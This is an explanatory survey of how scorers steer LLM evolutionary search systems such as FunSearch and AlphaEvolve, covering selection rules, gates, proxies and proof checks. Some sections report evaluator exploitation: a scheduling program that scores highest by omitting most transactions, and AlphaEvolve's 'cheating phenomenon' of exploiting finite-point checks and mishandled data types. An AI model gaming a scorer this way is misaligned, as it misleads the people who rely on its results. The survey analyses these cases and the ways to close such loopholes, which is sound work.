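# The scorers used by LLM evolutionary discovery systems, 2024 to 2026

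## How a scorer steers the search, and how scorers can be compared

An LLM evolutionary discovery system pairs a large language model (LLM), which writes programs, with an automatic procedure that scores them. The system keeps the programs with the best scores, shows some of them to the model, asks for an improved version, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Google DeepMind made the method widely known in December 2023 with FunSearch, which found new objects in combinatorics. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, worked on mathematics and on Google's computing infrastructure. Open-source systems, agents that speed up code for graphics processors, and pipelines that try to automate whole research projects have since adopted all or part of this loop.

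A scorer, also called an evaluator, is a procedure that scores candidates without a person judging each result. A candidate is either the program being tested or the object it produces, such as a packing of circles. According to one account, scorers moved from proofs and unit tests toward measured performance and results in deployment between 2024 and 2026. Checking this account requires care because a single system is usually reported with several numbers, and only some of them affected which programs the search kept.

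### The loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how FunSearch works. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The system draws two earlier programs, the parents, from its database.
2. It places both in a prompt, the weaker one first, and the LLM writes the next version.
3. The scorer runs the new program on a fixed set of inputs.
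4. If the program overruns its time or memory limit, or returns something invalid, the system throws it away. Otherwise the scorer combines the results on the different inputs into one number, for example their mean.
5. The program enters the database with its score and can become a parent in turn.

The draw in step 1 is random but tilted toward high scores. FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input, and picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

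$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

The draw is nearly even when the temperature $T$ is high and almost always picks the highest-scoring candidate when $T$ is low. FunSearch also keeps several separate populations, called islands, and every four hours it erases the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest.

In some later systems, the scorer can return more than a single number. In AlphaEvolve, the user's scoring function can return several numbers at once. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the scorer as a function that returns a number together with logs and other feedback. The EvoX system also rewrites its own rule for choosing parents when progress stalls.

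A search system can use scores to select parent programs, and it can also show them to the model in the prompt. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) separated the two effects on five tasks. Hiding the scores from the model while still selecting the best programs changed little (2.642 fell to 2.578 on a black-box optimization task, and 0.897 rose to 0.911 on a convolution task). Showing the scores but drawing the earlier programs at random lowered the same two results to 1.429 and 0.550. The scorer therefore seems to steer the search mostly by determining which code the model sees.

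### Three candidates and two scorers

A flaw in one benchmark shows how much that decision matters. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies forty times each on a task in which a program must order 300 database transactions, split into three workloads of 100, so that they finish quickly. The official score is $10^6/(1+\text{makespan})$, where the makespan is the total time the schedule takes. The scorer checked schedules for repeated transactions but not for missing ones.

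The table below compares the best program from each strategy as if all three were in one database. Each program's chance of becoming a parent comes from FunSearch's formula, with $T$ set to 5,000 for illustration.

| Program | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Official score | Chance of becoming a parent | Chance if the scorer demands a full schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 227 | 4,386 | 3% | 100% |
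| B | about 255 | about 200 | 4,973 | 4% | 0% |
| C | 3 | 46 | 21,277 | 93% | 0% |

Under the official score, nearly every new program would descend from C, which skips 297 of the 300 transactions. This is evaluator exploitation, a high score earned through a flaw in the scorer. Requiring a full schedule leaves only A. Scoring transactions finished per unit of makespan instead would give A about 1.32, B about 1.28 and C less than 0.07, but B would remain a likely parent even though it skips some transactions. Only two of the forty runs with C's strategy produced this exploit, so a researcher who ran the search once or twice would probably have missed it.

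### Gate, fitness score, later check

The requirement for a full schedule is a gate, so the system rejects any candidate that fails it, however good the candidate's other numbers are. The fitness score ranks the candidates that pass, and the system uses it to choose which ones to build on. A later check is any measurement made after the search has ended, so it can confirm or overturn a result but cannot affect the search.

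The same measurement can serve different purposes in different set-ups. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) lets users test candidates in stages of rising difficulty, where the score on an easier test determines whether a candidate advances to the next. Users can also have a separate LLM grade qualities such as simplicity, and choose whether to add that grade to the fitness score or use it to discard candidates.

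AlphaEvolve's data-centre example separates the validity check, the fitness score and the final evaluation. The system evolved a rule that ranks machines for an incoming computing job. Google's scheduler, Borg, had already narrowed the list to machines able to run the job, so the search needed no gate to reject invalid placements. A simulator replaying past workloads supplied the fitness score. After the search, the team tested the winning rule on recent workloads the search had not used, then deployed it and measured that it recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This well-known figure played no part in selecting parents during the search.

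Headlines tend to look like this because their writers want to show what a result was worth. In December 2025 Google Cloud advertised AlphaEvolve with the 0.7%, a 23% faster kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) and a 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models. The search for the kernel had minimized running time on real chips, so the 23% is the same kind of quantity as the fitness score. The 1% is a consequence that someone worked out later, but the list does not distinguish the two. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had helped a neural network find feasible solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases instead of 14%. Here too, readers have to check the scoring function to learn whether the percentage was what the search optimized or a consequence worked out later.

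A later check is still valuable evidence of quality. *CVEvolve* (2026) compared three systems that wrote programs for processing scientific data, and chose each system's best program by its error on a development set. On data held back from the search, the systems kept the same ranking, but their errors rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.23, from 0.46 to 0.50, and from 0.11 to 0.12.

### Nine kinds of scorer

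| Kind | Example | What a good result guarantees | Cost per candidate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Code confirms that no three vectors in a set sum to zero, then returns the set's size | The object exists and has that size | Often under a second, plus the time to build the object | Rounding errors or bugs in the checking code |
| Proof checker | Lean, a proof-checking language, accepts a proof of a bound | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Usually small | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
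| Unit or equivalence test | New code gives the same output as old code on random inputs | Agreement on the inputs tried | One run per input | Errors on inputs that nobody tried |
| Simulator score | A scheduler replays last month's workloads | Performance inside the model | Seconds to more than a day | Whatever the model leaves out |
| Benchmark score on stored data | Error on a labelled image set | Performance on those cases | One pass over the data, or a whole training run | Overfitting to the stored cases |
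| Hardware measurement | Running time of a kernel on a target chip | Speed on that machine, for those inputs | Repeated runs on scarce machines | Noise, caching, fast wrong answers |
| Model judge | An LLM grades a program's simplicity | Nothing about correctness | One or more model calls | Bias toward long or flattering text |
| Laboratory measurement | A battery cell charges and discharges until it fails | That sample behaved that way | Hours to days, plus materials | Misread instruments, unrepresentative samples |
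| Live metric | Computing capacity recovered on a fleet in use | What happened on that service in that period | Waiting time and risk to users | Other changes made at the same time |

Scorers vary enormously in how long they take to run. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to verify one of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication results at 0.7 milliseconds, compared with about 10 hours to simulate a light-trapping cavity, 11 to 27 hours for a large computer network, and about four days for a battery cell. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the 0.7 milliseconds covers only verifying a finished object, while a candidate in AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches was often a search program with a budget of, for example, 1,000 seconds to find one. Novikov and colleagues thought it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate.

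When a search can't run the real measurement on every candidate, it can use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute and stands in for the measurement. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail with a fluorescent protein. They trained a predictor on sequences close to the natural one and let it guide the search. As the candidates drifted away from the training data, predicted scores climbed to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Their own system, Janus, therefore uses proxies only to choose which candidates get a real evaluation, and every candidate must have one before it joins the population. The proxies are programs that an LLM writes and revises. On five engineering tasks, Janus reached on average 99% of the improvement of a version without proxies, with 59.1% fewer real evaluations. For classification, Janus's fitness score is still the simulation, because the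 proxies only select candidates for it.

Other recent designs also put a layer between the candidate and its score. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets LLM agents run their own experiments before they submit a candidate for formal scoring. In *MEMENTO* (2026), an LLM also writes the scoring programs, which are ordinary code, and a majority vote of several LLM judgments picks the one whose fitness score will steer the search.

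Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee on the list, with two qualifications. First, *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) points out that when an LLM translates a claim into formal language, the checker verifies the proof but not the faithfulness of the translation. The paper also separates correctness from completeness, a distinction that applies to exact checkers too, since confirming a set of 512 vectors does not show that no larger set exists. Second, a proof checker returns only yes or no, while a search that climbs by small improvements needs a score that shows which of two failures came closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for that reason. Proof checkers therefore probably appear mostly as gates and later checks, which is a reason for caution about any account in which scoring began with proofs.

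Some mathematical problems also lack an exact checker. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry and scored candidates by simulating a procedure on a finite list of test cases. A perfect score supports a conjecture but does not prove it, and its meaning depends on the test cases, the penalties and the tie-breaking rules. Even simple scoring code can have bugs that inflate scores. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes candidates that raised their score by returning an unexpected data type that the scoring function mishandled.

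*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks on an eight-rung ladder by whether a pass implies the claim is true and how hard it is to get a pass without deserving it. Proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests, then simulators and physical instruments on the third rung, with a model's own opinion at the bottom. The order seems about right as a ranking of certainty, but it reveals little about relevance, meaning how closely a check measures what people want. For example, a test can show with certainty that a kernel gives the right output on a given input without measuring its speed. If scoring did move from exact checkers toward laboratory instruments and live services, the scores became less certain but perhaps more relevant.

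### Three claims about movement

"Scoring has moved toward the real world" can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

It can mean that the scorer for the same task changed. The evidence would be scoring code from two searches on that task, run some time apart, with the earlier search using a calculation as the fitness score and the later one using a measurement. Data-centre scheduling would qualify if a later search had chosen among candidates by the capacity each one recovered on running machines. Deploying the winner of a simulated search does not qualify, because the search has already ended. In the four-step workflow that Google Cloud gave its customers in July 2026 (define, measure, optimize, apply), deployment is likewise the last step, after optimization.

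A shift in the overall mix of scorers can mean that people brought the method to new domains where a measurement is the natural scorer, as running time is for GPU code. Mathematicians could still be using exact checkers. A dated inventory of tasks and their fitness scores would show this, but the names of metrics are poor evidence for it. The benchmark tasks that Oved and colleagues used have labels such as throughput, transfer cost and goodput (the useful work a service completes), which sound like readings from a running service, but the scores for all three systems tasks are calculated. Two of the tasks have deterministic scorers, which give the same program the same score every time, and the transaction task draws a random workload and computes a makespan.

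Or it can mean only that authors report measured results more often. In that case, more deployment figures would appear in abstracts and announcements, but fitness scores would stay as they were. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, states that LLM-driven algorithm discovery "reached production deployment by 2025", and its examples include the Borg scheduling rule. That rule did reach production, but it was selected in a simulator. Sorting the published figures by role and year would support the reporting claim if later checks increased more than measured fitness scores. Companies also have good reason to publish successful deployments, so a rising count of deployment figures would be weak evidence for either of the other two claims.

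## FunSearch: exact counts and simulated bin packing

FunSearch, whose paper appeared online in December 2023 and in print in January 2024, is the natural starting point for judging whether scoring has changed in these systems. Its two main experiments used different kinds of scorer. In one, programs built mathematical sets and were scored by the number of elements in the set. In the other, programs packed randomly generated items into bins and scored better if they needed fewer bins.

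### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of vectors with $n$ entries, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors sum to zero when added entry by entry modulo 3. Geometrically, this means that no three points lie on a line. The cap set problem is to find the largest possible size of such a set for each $n$, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to $n=6$.

In a keynote, the paper's lead author, Romera Paredes (2024), separated two questions about a candidate: whether it is a cap set at all, and how many vectors it contains. The first would normally be a gate and the second a fitness score. FunSearch needed no separate gate here, because the LLM wrote only a function that gives each vector a priority. A fixed program, the skeleton, did the rest:

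1. It computes the priority of every vector.
2. It adds the vector with the highest priority to the set, then strikes out every vector that would complete a forbidden triple.
3. It repeats step 2 until no vectors remain.
4. It returns the size of the set, which is the score.

If the priority function gives all nine two-dimensional vectors the same value, the skeleton takes them in dictionary order. It adds (0,0) and (0,1), which rules out (0,2). Adding (1,0) rules out (2,0) and (2,2), and adding (1,1) rules out (1,2) and (2,1). No vectors remain, so the score is 4, the highest possible. Because the skeleton skips vectors that have been ruled out, a bad priority function can make the set smaller but can't make it invalid.

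In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and the same uninformative function scores only 256. The best construction known before FunSearch had 496 vectors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found one with 512. The exact count made each result trustworthy, but only 4 of their 140 runs reached 512.

The paper's other headline result concerns how fast cap sets grow with dimension. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is

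$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

The 512-vector set gives a lower bound of $512^{1/8}\approx 2.181$, which is below the previous best of 2.2180. Separate searches for admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions, improved the bound. The first found an admissible set of 792 vectors and raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the winning code and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. This search found a set of 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions, which raised the bound to 2.2202, still far below the known upper bound of 2.756.

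These searches also used the size of the set as the score. The capacity bound of 2.2202 was calculated from the set using existing mathematics, so it was not used to select programs. Admissible sets were much easier to find than the 512-vector cap set, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that all 15 of their runs beat the old bound.

One search added a second quantity to the count. The team wanted a version of the 792-vector program that people could read more easily, so they changed the score to

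$$s(A)=|A|-10^{-6}\,s_I(A).$$

Here $|A|$ is the size of the set, and $s_I(A)$ counts the vectors that the function ranked above some member of the set but that the skeleton had to reject. The penalty was meant to favor functions that describe the set more directly and so rely less on the skeleton to filter out their mistakes. There are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ vectors in 12 dimensions, so the penalty is always below 0.54, and one extra vector raises the score more than any reduction in the penalty could. The resulting program was longer, but it made the symmetry easier to see.

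FunSearch also used exact counts as scores on two further problems. On a question about error-free communication over a noisy channel, it found a set of 754 elements, up from the previous best of 748. In the corners problem, a relative of the cap set problem, the checking code had to solve a linear program to decide whether a set was valid, but the score was still the set's size.

### From several scores to one parent

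When FunSearch runs a program on several inputs, such as several dimensions or twenty packing problems, the program's overall score depends on how FunSearch combines the individual scores. The public code uses the score on the last input instead of the mean, so the order of the inputs matters. Grouping programs by their individual scores, and not just by the overall score, helps preserve different approaches.

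The temperature $T$ in the formula for choosing parents changes during the search:

$$T=T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $n$ is now the number of programs on the island, $T_0=0.1$ and $N=30{,}000$. The temperature falls steadily as programs accumulate, then jumps back to 0.1 and starts falling again.

With cap sets, this makes selection very strongly favour higher scores. Even at the highest temperature, a group whose score is one vector higher is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a parent. If the scorer returned fractions instead, such as 0.053 and 0.058, the same temperature would make the two groups almost equally likely to supply one. A score's effect on the search therefore depends on its units as well as on what it measures. Within a group, FunSearch also favours shorter programs, although length is not part of the score.

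FunSearch runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. The default limits for cap sets were 30 seconds and 2 GB, while bin-packing programs had 300 seconds and 5 GB. According to the pseudocode, a program that crashes, times out or returns an invalid result on one input loses only its score for that input, and FunSearch discards the program only if it fails on every input. FunSearch could therefore keep a program that finished in dimension 6 but timed out in dimension 8.

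Running time could disqualify a program but did not otherwise affect its fitness score, so two programs that built the same set in one second and in 29 seconds would score the same. The scorer ran on ordinary processors. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a two-million-program search for an admissible set would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400, using 15 graphics processors for an open LLM and five servers for scoring.

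### Online bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of fitting a list of items into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, each item must go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before the later items are known. Two simple rules are common in practice: first fit, which puts an item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that can still take it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority based on the item and the space left in the bins. The skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest priority.

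Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured performance against the $L_2$ bound, a number of bins that no packing can beat even if it sees all the items in advance. If the bound is 2,000 bins and a rule uses 2,106, the excess is

$$\frac{2106-2000}{2000}=5.3\%.$$

An excess of 0% may be impossible for an online rule. But the bound is the same for every rule, so on any one packing problem the rule with the smallest excess is the one that uses the fewest bins.

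The experiment used two kinds of items. In the first, sizes were spread evenly from 20 to 100 and each bin held 150, to match OR-Library, a standard public collection of test problems. In the second, sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a humped curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. The team kept three sets of problems apart for each:

| Items | Training problems, which steered the search | Validation problems, which picked the final rule | Test problems, a later check |
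|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Library type | 20 with 120 items | 20 with 250 items | 20 each with 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items |
| Weibull | 5 with 5,000 items | 5 with 5,000 items | 5 with 5,000 items, 5 with 10,000 and 1 with 100,000 |

The published results all come from the test problems. The figures below are the excess over the bound, so lower is better.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
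|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (250 items) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (500 items) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On OR1, the FunSearch function uses only about ten fewer bins in every 2,000 than best fit. The gain grows with the number of items, although no OR-type training problem had more than 120. The 0.03% comes from a single problem with twenty times as many items as the Weibull training problems. Ten separate runs averaged 0.44% on the 10,000-item problems, so the 0.32% in the table is somewhat better than a typical run. All ten beat both standard rules. The researchers excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, since these might work only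 at the size they were trained on.

These tests are good evidence that the rules carry over to longer lists, but weaker evidence that they carry over to a different mix of items, because the training and test items had the same distribution. The rules' advantage seems to depend partly on that mix. OR-type items are never smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled. Best fit sometimes leaves such gaps. The evolved rules tend to choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a gap large enough for a later item. If many items had size 5, a gap of 18 would still be useful, and the evolved rules would probably lose some of their advantage.

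The scorer counts exactly how many bins are used to pack a simulated stream of items. Google DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), gives allocating computing jobs in data centres as one reason to care about bin packing, but the experiment used neither recorded jobs nor real machines. AlphaEvolve's later search for a data-centre scheduling rule used recorded workloads instead of random items.

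### Why theorem proving did not fit

Romera-Paredes and colleagues name three conditions under which FunSearch works best. The scorer should be efficient. It should measure how much better one candidate is than another, rather than return only pass or fail. It should also be possible to write a skeleton with one isolated part for the LLM to improve. They left out theorem proving because it lacked a rich enough score.

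Their contrasting example is MAX-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values to satisfy as many clauses as possible. An assignment that satisfies 97 out of 100 clauses is better than one that satisfies 96, and a search can build on it. If the scorer reported only whether all 100 were satisfied, both assignments would simply fail. In a December 2024 update to their announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes described another good fit for FunSearch, programming contests for the best approximate solution. People wrote the backbone of the program, and the LLM evolved the function that guided it.

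The obstacle was the yes-or-no score, and some kinds of proof avoid it. Omar Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, a talk by another of the paper's authors, describes a search related to sum-of-squares proofs. Such a proof shows that a polynomial never falls below some value $\gamma$ by writing the polynomial minus $\gamma$ as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. A computer can look for the squares by solving an optimization problem, and the evolved code tries to make that problem smaller. For

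$$(x_1+x_2)^2+(x_3+x_4)^2+(x_4+x_5)^2,$$

treating all five variables together requires 15 unknown coefficients, while treating them in the three obvious pairs requires nine. This size gives the search something to improve gradually. The early results include a more concise proof for a problem in quantum physics.

The original FunSearch's scorer counted vectors and never checked an argument, though its results were also proofs in a sense, since a cap set of 512 vectors proves that the largest one has at least 512. Some of the vocabulary may have suggested that the scorer checked proofs. Omar Fawzi's slides, for example, credit the method's success partly to a "formal verification skeleton", which in the cap set search means the code that can build only valid sets, not a proof checker such as Lean. Other researchers were already using LLMs to guide the search for formal proofs, which Romera-Paredes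 and colleagues describe as another line of research.

Unit tests had little role either. FunSearch's pseudocode uses the name "tests" for its inputs, but each one produces a number, such as the size of a set, rather than a pass or fail. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also say they had not explored edits that make a program faster without changing what it does, a task for which unit tests and measured running time are the obvious scorers.

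FunSearch, the first paper in this line of work, used both exact counts and simulated performance as scores. Later systems that score scheduling rules in a simulator extend its bin-packing experiment, which had already taken the method from mathematics to scheduling. A score based on measured speed or on a live service would be a departure, because FunSearch used running time only to stop slow programs.

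## Mathematics after FunSearch: AlphaEvolve's checkers and machine-checked proofs

Google DeepMind's mathematical work after FunSearch went in two directions. AlphaEvolve still scored mathematical objects with code that measures them, as FunSearch had, but it let that code run much longer and return more than one number. In 2026 the company published two projects that used the proof checker Lean inside the search. FunSearch was unsuited to theorem proving because a proof checker only answers yes or no, so a search for proofs needed another way to tell promising unfinished proofs from hopeless ones.

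### AlphaEvolve's scoring function

An AlphaEvolve user marks the parts of a program that the LLM may change and writes a Python function, `evaluate`, that runs each candidate program and returns a dictionary of named numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to maximize. Novikov and colleagues give the example of searching for the largest graph with some property. Here `evaluate` runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size. Scorers for mathematical problems are typically about this simple, but `evaluate` can also train a neural network and return its accuracy.

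| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Numbers optimized | One | One or several |
| Programs the LLM writes per search | Millions | Thousands |

AlphaEvolve can evaluate each candidate for longer because it needs far fewer of them. At the upper end of about 100 compute-hours per candidate, testing two million programs would take roughly 23,000 years of processor time. Testing 2,000 would take 200,000 hours, which 10,000 processors could finish in less than a day if the work divides evenly. The staged tests reduce the computing time further by eliminating weak programs early.

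Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several metrics often improved the result on the main one, even when the user cared about no others. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to work differently, so the LLM sees a more varied set of examples. Some metrics may therefore guide the search without measuring anything the user wants. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model for grading, but Novikov and colleagues had not optimized the system for this.

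### Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method for 4×4 matrices of real or complex numbers that used fewer than 49 and could also be applied to blocks in this way. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 for matrices with complex entries.

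Each method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers, a tensor, as a sum of simple terms. The number of terms, called the rank of the decomposition, is exactly the number of multiplications. AlphaEvolve did not write these decompositions directly. It evolved a program that looks for them by starting from random numbers and adjusting them to reduce an error. The scorer worked as follows:

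1. It ran the program on a chosen set of matrix sizes, starting from many random seeds.
2. It rounded every entry of the resulting decomposition to the nearest integer or half-integer.
3. For each size, it recorded the lowest rank reached and the share of seeds that reached it.

The rounding makes the result exact. A decomposition with an entry of 0.4998 might reproduce the matrix product only approximately, and a scorer that tolerated small errors could accept it. A computer can store 0.5 exactly, so after rounding, numerical error can't cause the scorer to accept a wrong answer. The researchers also prompted the LLM to aim for solutions close to whole numbers.

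The share of seeds lets the search choose between programs that tie on rank, which happens often because rank is a whole number. If two programs both reach rank 49, but one does so from 2% of its seeds and the other from 30%, the second is probably the better one to build on.

The LLM made 15 changes to reach the program that found the 48-multiplication method. These included rewriting the program's loss function, the error that it tries to reduce while running, to add random noise and a penalty for entries far from half-integers. A program could not cheat by changing its own loss, because the scorer evaluated only the rounded decomposition.

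AlphaEvolve beat the best known rank on 14 of the 54 sizes the team tried, matched it on 38 and fell short on two. The table gives some of the gains and both failures.

| Matrices multiplied | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×4 and 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 and 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 and 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 and 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 4×4 and 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 and 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

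Other researchers found a 90-multiplication method for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix at about the same time. The evolved programs often ran out of memory on matrices larger than 5×5 when the team tried 1,000 seeds on a single accelerator.

The score counted multiplications, not running time, though these results are often described as faster algorithms. Running time on a real chip also includes additions and moving data. In the terms used for FunSearch, the checker is still exact, but the candidates take more compute.

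### Searching for constructions

The AlphaEvolve white paper also reports on more than 50 problems where the goal is to find a mathematical object with the best possible value of some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, it found 593 equal spheres that can all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Some gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The problems included packing circles, which later open-source systems adopted as a shared benchmark.

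Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, a study whose authors include the mathematician Terence Tao, extended this work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, and the study also reports the problems where it failed. One of the problems shows what the scores look like. Take a function $f$ that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, and compute

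$$R(f)=\frac{\max_t \int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

The aim is to make $R$ as small as possible. A flat function gives 2. A function with height 2 on the left half of the interval and 1 on the right half gives 16/9, or about 1.78. A smooth curve gives $\pi/2\approx 1.571$, once conjectured to be the optimum. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.50992, and the white paper lowered it to 1.5053.

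The score of any valid function is an upper bound on the smallest possible $R$, and the best proved lower bound is 1.28. AlphaEvolve builds examples, so it can usually improve only one of the two bounds.

In most of these searches, the candidate was again a search program with a time limit. It started from the best object found so far, and its score was that of the best object it produced. Later programs start from better objects, so they can score higher than earlier ones without being better programs. This does little harm when the researchers want only the object.

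For other problems, the researchers wanted a rule that works at every size rather than one good object, so they used a "generalizer mode", in which the scorer averages a program's results over many sizes. The prompt also influences the search. On one problem about sets of points in a plane, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions once the prompt stated that a better size was possible, even though the researchers still measured only the size.

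### Loopholes in numerical checks

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of real solutions. Sources of these loopholes included unreliable answers from cheap language models and checks that tested only a finite number of points for a condition that must hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes every test because it is zero at those points, but it is negative everywhere between them. A person would be unlikely to write this by accident, but a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps whatever scores best is quite likely to find something like it if breaking the rule improves the score.

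A finer grid only shrinks the loophole, but a margin can close it. If the function's slope is never steeper than $L$ and the test points are $\delta$ apart, no point is more than $\delta/2$ from a test point, so the function can drop by at most $L\delta/2$ between tests. Requiring a value of at least $L\delta/2$ at every test point guarantees that the function is never negative, but it also makes the scorer reject some valid functions.

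It is often better to restrict candidates to a form that a finite calculation can check completely. Rounding did this for matrix multiplication, and using step functions does it for the problem of minimizing $R$. The scorer can confirm that a step function is never negative by checking the height of each step. The graph of the integral in the numerator against $t$ consists of straight segments, so its maximum is at a corner. For the two-step function with heights 2 and 1, the corners have heights 1, 1 and 1/4, and the square of the total area is 9/16, so the score is exactly 16/9.

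Making a checker stricter can conflict with giving the search a score it can improve gradually. One problem in the study asks for cylinders that all touch one another. A scorer that only counted touching cylinders would give a pair that narrowly misses no more credit than a pair far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a continuous score based on distances. However, a computed distance very close to zero does not prove contact, so a smoother score can leave more work for a stricter check at the end. They also found that some scorers led the search to trivial solutions that were valid but useless. They conclude that the choice of verifier strongly affects the quality of what AlphaEvolve finds.

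### Proof as a later check

Even a scorer without loopholes can test only finitely many cases, and mathematicians usually want a statement that covers every case. In the study's work on Kakeya sets, the team went from tested cases to a general statement. The points in this problem have three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at $p$. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible.

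The fitness score was the average size of the sets, suitably scaled, over many large values of $p$. Once AlphaEvolve had a construction that did well for many primes, the team gave it to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, and asked for a formula for its size and a proof. One such formula, for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, is

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18.$$

The team compared such formulas with the sizes the computer had recorded. For $p=5$, the formula gives 53, which matches a direct count of the points in the construction (53 out of 125). Agreement at several primes made an error unlikely but did not rule one out. The team therefore had AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, turn one of the proofs into a version that Lean could check.

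This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained what it needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. It also gave no exact formula to compare with the recorded sizes, so the mathematicians checked the argument by hand, as they did in five dimensions. In all these cases, the proofs came after the search and did not affect which programs AlphaEvolve kept.

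Researchers have also used Lean to check other AI-written mathematics after it was written. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translates finished research papers into Lean. One of the papers answers a question that Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980. An AI agent had solved the main case in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version of the paper is 8,513 lines long.

### AlphaProof Nexus

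*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) moved Lean into the search loop. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a theorem stated in Lean without a proof. The work first appeared in May 2026, and a Chinese news report, *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026), covered its publication in *Science* that October.

The candidates are proof sketches. Lean has a command, `sorry`, that lets a writer skip a step and come back to it, so a sketch can contain a finished outline with gaps in it. In the full version of the system, one turn of the loop works like this:

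1. The system draws a sketch from its database, along with two others for inspiration.
2. An LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the sketch. Lean compiles each edit and returns any error messages. The LLM can also ask AlphaProof to fill particular gaps.
3. At the end of the session, software checks that the sketch compiles and that the original theorem is unchanged. A sketch that fails does not enter the database.
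4. If the sketch has no gaps left, a stricter check confirms that it relies on no forbidden assumptions, and the search stops. If gaps remain, the sketch joins the database with notes on which of them AlphaProof could prove or disprove.

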